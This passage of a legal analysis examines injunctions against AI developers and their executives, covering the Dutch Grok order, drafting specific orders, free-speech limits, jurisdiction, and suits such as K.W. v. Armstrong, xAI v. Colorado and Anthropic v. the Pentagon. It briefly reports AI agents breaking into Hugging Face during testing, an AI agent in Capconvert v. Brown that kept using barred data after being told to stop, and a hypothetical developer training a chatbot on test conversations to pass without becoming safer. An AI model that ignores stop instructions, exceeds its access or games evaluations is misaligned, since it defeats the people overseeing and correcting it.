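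The ruling weakens the San Francisco nonprofits' hacking claim, which relies on the same statutes. But OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, not running them for a customer, so a court could treat OpenAI as the user. The Ninth Circuit also limited its decision to Comet's dealings with Amazon and left tort claims open. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that judges will look more closely at how much a provider helps its users' agents, and will treat a provider that helps too much as the legally responsible actor.

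State attorneys general often have an easier task. Florida's appeals courts generally presume irreparable harm when a government sues to enforce its police power, so Uthmeier may not have to prove that money would be inadequate. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California courts presume that the public's harm outweighs the defendant's if the government will probably win under a statute that provides for injunctions. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm from the order.

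In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that federal agencies must meet the ordinary test unless Congress clearly provided another. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act provides another test, under which judges weigh the equities and the FTC's likelihood of success. It does not mention irreparable harm. Emergency orders against named executives are routine in these cases. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California froze assets in a case against GrowthCave, which sold business opportunities (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Ex Parte Application for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). The defendants included Lucas Lee-Tyson, both individually and as an officer or owner of the company.

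### When the defendant has already stopped

A developer that faces a lawsuit may withdraw the product and tell the judge that no order is necessary. The Supreme Court considered this tactic in *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953). The government had sued John Hancock for sitting on the boards of competing companies, and had sued the companies too. Hancock soon resigned from the boards in question. The Court held that the cases could continue because he was free to return, but it let the trial judge refuse an injunction because the government had not shown enough danger that he would.

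Later decisions made it harder for a defendant to end a case by stopping the challenged conduct. Under *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the case ends only if it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. OpenAI's pause in training is unlikely to meet that standard, though it could persuade a judge that Florida has no immediate need for a temporary order.

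Some judges turn the defendant's promise into an order. OpenAI had already suspended the account of Jane Doe's former boyfriend when Judge Harold Kahn heard her request on April 13. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Kahn ordered the company to keep it suspended until May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction. The order required little of OpenAI if the company meant to keep its word, but it also prevented OpenAI from reversing the ban on its own, as it had done in August 2025.

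### The Dutch order against Grok

A court in Amsterdam faced the same defense on a much larger scale. Elon Musk announced in late December 2025 that users of X, his social network, could edit posted pictures with xAI's chatbot Grok. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images by January 9, including 23,338 that appeared to depict children. On February 4, Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, demanded that the companies behind Grok and X stop this. It sued after receiving no reply.

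The companies said they had added effective safeguards in January. In early March their lawyers "categorically" denied that Grok could still undress real people or produce child sexual abuse material, but on March 9 Offlimits used it to make a video of a real man undressing. Judge E.A. Messer also noticed that the companies called it impossible to generate abuse images of children while arguing that no one could guarantee full compliance. The court therefore doubted that the safeguards worked, and on March 26 it granted these prohibitions:

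| Company | What the court forbade |
|---|---|
| xAI, which runs Grok | Generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent |
| xAI | Producing, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing child sexual abuse images in the Netherlands through Grok's image functions |
| X Corp., which runs X outside Europe | Offering Grok on X while xAI breaks the first prohibition |
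| X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs X in Europe | Offering Grok on X while xAI breaks either prohibition |

Each company also had to tell Offlimits in writing how it had complied. A company that disobeys owes €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, a limit it would reach after 100 days. A company of xAI's size could afford to pay that, so supporters of personal orders can cite the cap as an example of a fine that might not deter.

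The companies argued, much as Perplexity did, that the user makes the image and Grok is only a tool. The Amsterdam District Court answered that xAI is the right party to prevent unlawful images because it controls what Grok can do, whether or not it is liable for them itself. The Ninth Circuit differed partly because it was interpreting a computer-crime statute and wanted to avoid making ordinary shoppers into criminals, while the Dutch court applied privacy law and a general duty of care.

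Offlimits obtained its order 50 days after its first letter without suing Musk, although he had announced the feature himself. No appeal or penalty payment appears to have become public. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed more rules or better enforcement of those it had. The Dutch case supports better enforcement, since the judge needed no AI statute to issue the order.

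### Two ways to draft the order

Under Federal Rule 65(d)(1), an injunction must state its terms specifically and describe the forbidden or required acts "in reasonable detail", without referring to the complaint or another document. Florida's rule is similar, so a judge could not simply forbid "the practices described in the complaint", which was the state's broadest request in June.

Take the earlier example of the teenagers' chatbot that gave self-harm advice in 5 percent of test conversations, against a company limit of 0.5 percent. A worried plaintiff might propose this order:

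> The defendants shall not deploy unsafe models.

The chief executive could not tell from this order whether a 1 percent rate is safe, or whether the order covers products already on sale. The judge would not decide what "unsafe" means until a contempt hearing, after the alleged violation. For this reason, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), threw out an order to maintain a "reasonably designed" data-security program.

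Naming a place in the order does not solve the problem. In *Hughey v. JMS Development* (1996), the same court rejected an order that named a housing development but forbade only stormwater discharges that would violate the Clean Water Act. The order required the developer to obey the law, which it already had to do.

A better draft would be:

> Until this court orders otherwise, the Company and its chief executive shall not offer the open-ended conversation feature of Chatbot A, or of any later version under any name, in Florida to accounts that the Company's age check identifies as belonging to users under 18. The Company may offer the feature to those accounts seven days after it files a report from Laboratory B showing that the feature gave advice on self-harm in no more than 0.5 percent of the 2,000 test conversations described in the schedule below.

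A real order would also give the executive's name.

| Part of the order | Wording | Dispute it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| System | Chatbot A and later versions under any name | Whether an update or a new name escapes the order |
| Feature | Open-ended conversation | Whether a homework tool must close too |
| User group | Accounts that the age check identifies as under 18 | Whether one teenager who fools the check puts the company in contempt |
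| Place | Florida | Whether the company must act in other states |
| Condition for release | A named laboratory's result on a fixed test | When the ban ends |

The release condition is the part most open to challenge. The company set the 0.5 percent limit itself, and no statute made it binding, so the plaintiff would need expert evidence that releasing the chatbot above that limit is unlawful. The developer might also train the chatbot on the published test conversations, so that the chatbot could pass without becoming safer. Laboratory B could avoid this by testing with new conversations of the same kind.

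An injunction should not burden the defendant more than necessary to cure the violation. If the developer's only violation was advertising an untested chatbot as "tested and safe", the judge should order the developer to correct the advertising. An order to keep teenagers off the product would require proof that offering it to them is itself unlawful.

American courts have enforced orders against specific product features. In 2006, a judge in a patent case ordered the satellite-television company EchoStar to disable the recording function in certain receivers, including many already in customers' homes. EchoStar rewrote the software and left the function on, arguing that the new version did not infringe. In *TiVo v. EchoStar* (2011), an appeals court upheld a finding of contempt because EchoStar had not disabled the function as the order required.

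### What the chief executive would have to do

*Capconvert v. Brown* (2026) suggests that sending one instruction may not be enough for an executive to comply with a stop order. Benjamin Brown left Capconvert, a search-marketing agency, and ran a competitor called Signyl. Capconvert accused him of using its confidential information to build Signyl's AI models. It obtained a temporary restraining order against both Brown and his company, followed by a preliminary injunction on May 26 (Tushnet 2026, *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*).

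The restraining order covered Capconvert's information and also barred the defendants from using any bot or AI agent developed, trained or prompted with it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). Brown said he told his agent to "Stop working" and to disable its scheduled jobs, but the agent kept using the data through what Brown called a background process.

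Brown argued that this was the agent's activity and not his own. On July 28, a federal magistrate judge said that the distinction "rings hollow" because Brown had a duty not to use any such agent. The judge also rejected his excuse that he was a "lay person", since he was making a technical argument about his compliance without having consulted an expert. The judge found that the defendants had violated the order and required them to explain why they should not be held in contempt for resisting a forensic examination of one of Brown's devices. No final sanction has been reported.

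Brown ran the agents himself, whereas the chief executive of a large developer would rely on employees. To comply with the second draft order, that executive should:

1. tell the responsible team in writing to switch off the feature for the covered accounts and cancel any scheduled release;
2. have engineers look for other routes to the feature, such as partners' apps, and for AI agents that could turn it back on;
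3. have someone outside the team test it with covered accounts, and repeat the test after each update;
4. ask the judge before launching anything that might count as a later version.

An executive who did this would have good evidence of a "reasonable and diligent effort" even if they missed a few accounts. The work is largely the same if the order names only the company, but naming the executive makes it harder for them to leave the checking to someone else.

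### The free-speech objection

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech in advance, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), officials used a public-nuisance statute to shut down Jay Near's newspaper, which had accused local officials of corruption. The Supreme Court reversed, 5–4. A developer would cite the case against a nuisance injunction that restricted what a chatbot can say.

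Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Character.AI's developers raised the issue in the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, comparing its characters to those in video games. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage". She did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. The case settled before she could rule further on the issue.

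*Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) argues that the Constitution protects many chatbot outputs. *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the protection is much weaker because a chatbot responds to individual users and is not a public square. In October 2026, both sides were still arguing the point in a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, in which a widow said the First Amendment could not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

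The users' right to receive information seems the developers' best argument, because it does not depend on whether a machine can have something to say. But even Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, accepts that courts can act against AI speech in some circumstances. He would look at what a regulation is trying to do and how its enforcement would affect speech. On that approach, the wording of an injunction matters a great deal:

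| Order | Likely free-speech difficulty |
|---|---|
| The chatbot may not discuss suicide | Severe, because it would also block news and advice on getting help |
| The chatbot may not give minors instructions for self-harm | Substantial, though the order is narrow and protects children |
| The company may not use rewards to prolong minors' conversations | Moderate, because it concerns design |
| The company may not collect young children's data without consent | Small, because it concerns data |
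| The company may not falsely advertise the chatbot as "tested and safe" | Small, because the Constitution does not protect false advertising |

A recent ruling on social media supports the distinction between design and content. On August 5, 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused a request by TikTok, Meta and YouTube to block California's limits on personalized feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the ruling as treating such a feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests and not as speech. A chatbot writes new sentences, so the comparison works better for features that prolong a conversation than for the conversation itself. Florida's request to limit ChatGPT's first-person language falls in between, because it concerns design but would also dictate wording.

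Blocking a single account might violate the user's rights. OpenAI made this argument to Judge Kahn against the order Jane Doe wanted, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), which relied on a research assistant who followed the hearing, the judge did not discuss the argument. The judge should have addressed it, but *Packingham* concerned a whole class of people and many websites, while Kahn's order covered one man for about three weeks, after evidence that he had used the service to harass someone.

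Timing also matters, because a temporary order restricts speech before anyone has proved it unlawful. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), California's Supreme Court held that a judge could forbid a woman from repeating statements that a trial had found defamatory. A plaintiff who wants to control what a chatbot says will therefore have a better chance after trial, and should ask for changes to design, data or access in the meantime. The second draft order would still meet some resistance, because its release condition depends on what the chatbot says.

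### How far the order reaches

A state judge can order a defendant properly before the court to act outside the state. But a state's consumer-protection law mainly protects people in that state, so an order limited to Florida accounts is safer than a national one.

Developers can comply with such limits. Minnesota's ban on AI nudification tools took effect on August 1, 2026, and xAI changed Grok there (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). xAI also sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in his official capacity to block enforcement. The suit is a modern version of the railroad shareholders' case against Edward Young, who held the same office in 1907. Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a preliminary injunction on September 4. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), he found no immediate, irreparable harm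 to the company and left the free-speech question undecided.

Geographic limits work less well when the people who need protection are not the users. The Dutch order protects residents of the Netherlands, but an xAI user in Texas can upload a photograph of a woman who lives there. Offlimits (2026) argues that because Grok does not check where the people in pictures live, xAI can no longer offer the undressing function anywhere. Withdrawing the function worldwide is probably the only reliable way to comply, although the judge did not order that.

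The threat of jail is also weaker when the executive is in another state. If a Florida judge held a Californian executive in civil contempt, Florida officers could not go to California to make the arrest. The judge could still fine the company and have the executive arrested on a visit to Florida. Federal courts can have people arrested for civil contempt anywhere in the country when the injunction enforces federal law, but Florida is suing under state law.

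*Trump v. CASA*, the 2025 ruling against universal injunctions, lets federal judges give plaintiffs "complete relief" but no more. Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained that an order to turn down loud music may help the whole street, because the judge cannot protect one neighbor without protecting the others. A subscriber deceived by a developer could get complete relief without a nationwide shutdown. But if an AI agent had attacked a hospital, protecting the hospital might require the developer to restrict the agent for every user, since any of them could set off another attack. A class action could also justify a broader order. *CASA* does not bind state courts.

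Once a developer publishes model weights, no court can recall them. California courts faced a similar problem with a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, the state's Supreme Court held in 2003 that an injunction against posting the code could be consistent with the First Amendment. The next year, an appeals court overturned the injunction because the code had spread so widely that it was no longer a secret. A court likewise could not hold an AI developer's chief executive in contempt for failing to retrieve files from strangers. A plaintiff who wants to stop such a model has to sue before its release, when the harm is hardest to prove and an order most resembles a ban on publishing.

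## When a government stands behind the AI system

A person harmed by a state agency's AI system can use *Ex parte Young* directly by suing the official who runs the system. Section 1983, a federal civil-rights statute, provides the cause of action by letting people sue state officials who violate their federal rights.

### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor records a person's needs, and software converts them into a dollar limit on that person's care. The software is a statistical model, much simpler than a chatbot, but the dispute over it, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, involved a problem that also arises with more advanced AI. The state relied on a computer's prediction without explaining it to the people affected.

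In July 2011, Idaho's health department changed the model. The starting figure for each budget, before the model added or subtracted money for particular needs, fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The model also stopped counting whether someone needed help moving around. Many budgets fell, and the department gave no reasons in the letters announcing the new amounts. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the plaintiffs alleged cuts of up to 40 percent and said the department had called its formula a trade secret.

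Twelve people sued in January 2012. The defendants included the department's director, Richard Armstrong, in his "official capacity", meaning as the holder of that office. A preliminary injunction restored the plaintiffs' earlier budgets, and in 2014 Judge B. Lynn Winmill extended it to all of the more than 3,000 people in the program.

Idaho argued that the Eleventh Amendment barred the injunction, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), citing *Ex parte Young*. The injunction raised budgets from then on but did not compensate anyone for services they had already lost, so it was permitted under *Edelman*. It was still expensive. The ACLU of Idaho puts the restored assistance at over $16 million (*Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*), while National Law Review puts it at about $30 million a year.

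The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how badly the state had built the model. The department started with records for 3,512 participants, but errors and missing information left only 733 usable. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The department's staff estimated that the model would give 10 to 15 percent of participants too little money. Employees had once reviewed disputed figures by hand and raised 62 percent of them, but the department had abolished that review. It had never checked whether the model was cutting budgets arbitrarily.

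Appeals did little to correct these errors. Participants had to show a "health and safety" need, a phrase neither the legislature nor the department had defined. They also could not use the assessor's scoring booklet at the hearing, partly because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential.

Winmill held that the model's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which count as property, and so violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. He did not forbid Idaho to use a formula. He gave the department 90 days to produce plans to:

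- improve the model and test it regularly;
- define "health and safety";
- let participants use the booklet in appeals;
- find a suitable person to help each participant appeal.

The parties then settled, and the department agreed to introduce a new model. Winmill later set a deadline of June 2022, which the department missed. Its chosen replacement failed because Winmill ruled that participants must be able to see the user's manual in some cases and the publisher stopped working with Idaho. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), he held the department in civil contempt, mainly because it had decided on its own to delay. The sanction was mild, and nobody went to jail. The department had to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring.

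Winmill wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements meant to reform entire departments. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state still has not introduced a fair system. Meanwhile, each participant keeps the highest budget they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

The case protected its plaintiffs for more than a decade, but it has not given them a better model. A court can stop an official from using an unreliable system much more easily than it can make an agency build a reliable one. Naming Armstrong personally also mattered very little, since the 2025 decision still carried his name years after he had left the department.

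### xAI against Colorado's attorney general

AI developers also sue state officials to block enforcement of state laws, as the railroad's shareholders did in 1907. In April 2026, xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asked a federal court to stop Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, from enforcing the state's AI law against the company.

The law, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Developers would have to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and disclose the risks. Each violation could cost $20,000. xAI argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change what its chatbot Grok says. It also argued that the law was vague and regulated conduct outside Colorado. Its equal-protection claim concerned an exemption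 for systems used to increase diversity.

xAI had no trouble choosing a defendant, because the statute gives the attorney general "exclusive authority to enforce" it. The Texas abortion providers lost most of their case because their legislature had given no official that role. Weiser was also a reluctant opponent. According to the complaint, he had called the legislation "really problematic" in 2025.

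The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the department relied on a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and raised two equal-protection claims. It argued first that the law compels discrimination, because developers would have to adjust their models by race or sex to avoid statistical disparities. It also argued that the law's diversity exemption authorizes discrimination. The department did not need *Ex parte Young*, because states have no immunity from suits by the federal government.

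All three parties asked the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might change the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a pause on April 27. The state may not investigate or penalize alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days to file a new motion after Weiser issues final rules or the legislature replaces the law.

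xAI therefore got most of the benefit of a preliminary injunction before a judge had considered any of its arguments. No court appears to have ruled on those arguments since. If legislators replace the law, xAI will have to show that the new version is unconstitutional too.

xAI has had less success elsewhere. It sued in December 2025 over a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that a district judge refused a preliminary injunction and that xAI appealed. A judge also refused to block Minnesota's nudification law in September. *Ex parte Young* allowed xAI to bring these cases, but it did not strengthen the company's constitutional arguments.

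### Why federal officials are different

*Ex parte Young* concerns state immunity. The federal government has its own immunity, and the Supreme Court limited the ways around it in *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949). The War Assets Administration had agreed to sell surplus coal to a company but then arranged to sell it to someone else, so the company sought an injunction against the agency's head. The Court treated this as a suit against the United States and dismissed it. It said a plaintiff could get an injunction against a federal official who had exceeded the powers granted by Congress or violated the Constitution, but not against one who had only broken a contract.

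In 1976, Congress removed most of this obstacle by amending the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The APA now waives federal immunity when a plaintiff challenges official action as unlawful and seeks a remedy other than money damages. It also lets people challenge most final agency decisions, and a judge can set aside those that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's legal powers. The plaintiff can sue the agency itself, so naming an official is usually a formality.

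Opponents of a federal AI system would normally use this route. In October 2025, for example, three labor unions, including the United Auto Workers, sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. They alleged that the government uses AI to search visa holders' social media posts for political views it dislikes.

The president is an exception because the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency under the APA. Judges are also very reluctant to enjoin a president. Plaintiffs instead sue the people who carry out the president's orders. When President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of steel mills, the companies that owned them sued his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

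### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began with a contract. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of the company's Claude models, but Anthropic refused to allow two of those uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then took four steps to exclude the company, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

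| Government action in 2026 | Effect | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's announcement, February 27 | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | A California judge granted relief against agencies that carried it out |
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | Told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic | The same judge held it unlawful |
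| Designation as a "supply chain risk" under a defense procurement statute, March 3 | Excluded Anthropic from supplying the department's national security systems | The same judge held it unlawful |
| A parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law, early March | Let the Pentagon bar Anthropic's products from its work | An appeals court in Washington upheld it |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on three main grounds in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on August 27, 2026.

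Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. In the four-page memo that justified the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

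She also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before imposing the exclusion. Under the APA, she found that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to cut ties with the company, and that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The regulations also required a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it.

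Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had no legal authority to order agencies to stop using its products. This was the closest to *Larson*'s rule about officials who exceed their powers. Lin thought the company had supported it with only passing references to procurement statutes. The government also objected that she could not issue a judgment against the president. She replied that he was not a party and that the relief applied to the agencies.

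Anthropic challenged the parallel designation separately. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 law lets an excluded company take its case to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it two to one on September 25. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing some national-security tasks.

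Lin and Katsas applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about how reasonable the government's fear was. In practice, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the broader measures, including Hegseth's order to contractors. But she said agencies could lawfully stop buying from the company, and MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its transition away from Anthropic's technology by June. An injunction against one official decision may achieve little if the official can reach much the same result under another statute.

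### Private contractors

The California case also shows why suing an AI supplier's chief executive may not stop a government deployment. According to undisputed evidence before Lin, once the Pentagon is running a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see the Pentagon's prompts. It restricts use only by contract. A court could order Dario Amodei not to supply another model, but he could not switch off one the Pentagon already had. Only the government could do that, so the plaintiff would need an order against the Pentagon.

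A contractor may also have a defense based on its work for the government. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company building dikes on the Missouri River for the federal government had eroded part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable if Congress had validly authorized the work and the company had simply carried it out. A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its instructions or if the government had no power to give them. The second condition resembles the reasoning in *Ex parte Young*, where an invalid law could not protect the official who enforced it.

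The Supreme Court weakened the defense in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026). GEO runs a private immigration detention center in Colorado. Detainees accused it of forcing them to clean common areas and of paying them only a dollar a day for other work. A trial judge rejected GEO's *Yearsley* defense, and the company wanted to appeal immediately, as a defendant with immunity from suit often can. The justices held that GEO had to wait until the end of the case because *Yearsley* provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit.

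Suppose an AI company supplies software that an immigration agency uses to choose whom to detain. If the agency validly authorized everything the company did, the company's defense would probably protect its executives as well. If the company went beyond its instructions, the plaintiff could sue it directly. Naming an executive would not solve an immunity problem in either case. It could help only for ordinary reasons, such as when the executive is about to start a new firm.

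### Tribal enterprises

Native American tribes have sovereign immunity, which can extend to businesses they own. In *Michigan v. Bay Mills Indian Community* (2014), Michigan sued a tribe that had opened a casino outside its reservation. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that immunity barred the suit, even though the casino was a commercial business on land Michigan claimed the power to regulate. But the majority said Michigan could seek an injunction against the tribal officials or employees responsible for illegal gambling.

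Suits involving tribal businesses come closest to what supporters of personal orders against AI executives want. The business has immunity, but its managers can face an injunction. The injunction can even address violations of state law outside tribal land, which *Pennhurst* does not allow in a federal suit against state officials. In *Gingras v. Think Finance* (2019), a federal appeals court let Vermont borrowers seek an injunction under state law against the officers of an online tribal lender.

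No major AI developer appears to be a tribal enterprise, but one could try to become a tribe's partner to avoid state regulation, as some payday lenders did. It would first have to show that the business really belonged to the tribe. In *People v. Miami Nation Enterprises* (2016), California's Supreme Court placed that burden on the business and told courts to examine factors such as who controls it and who receives the money. A chatbot company that gave a tribe a small share of its revenue but kept control would probably fail the test, and the state could sue the company itself. If the company passed, tribal immunity would block that suit, but the state could seek an injunction against the manager who runs the chatbot.

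### Companies owned by foreign states

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign governments, and companies in which they directly own a majority of the shares, from lawsuits in US courts. Its most important exception covers commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. A state-owned company that sold chatbot subscriptions to Americans would normally lose its immunity in a case about that service, so the plaintiff could sue the company itself. The Act would not apply to a privately owned foreign developer such as China's DeepSeek.

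A free release is a harder case. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research center backed by Abu Dhabi's government, publishes the weights of its Falcon models for download. Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by asking whether private businesses do the same kind of thing, and many private developers publish weights. But if the institute published the weights from abroad, the plaintiff would still have to show a direct effect in the United States.

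Suing the institute's director would help little. In *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the 1976 Act does not protect individual officials, but noted that they may have a separate immunity under older law. It also warned that some suits against officials are really suits against the foreign state. An American court might have no power over a director who worked entirely in Abu Dhabi, and it could not have that person arrested there for contempt. Suing an American company that offers the model to customers in the United States would be more practical, because a court can order that company to stop.
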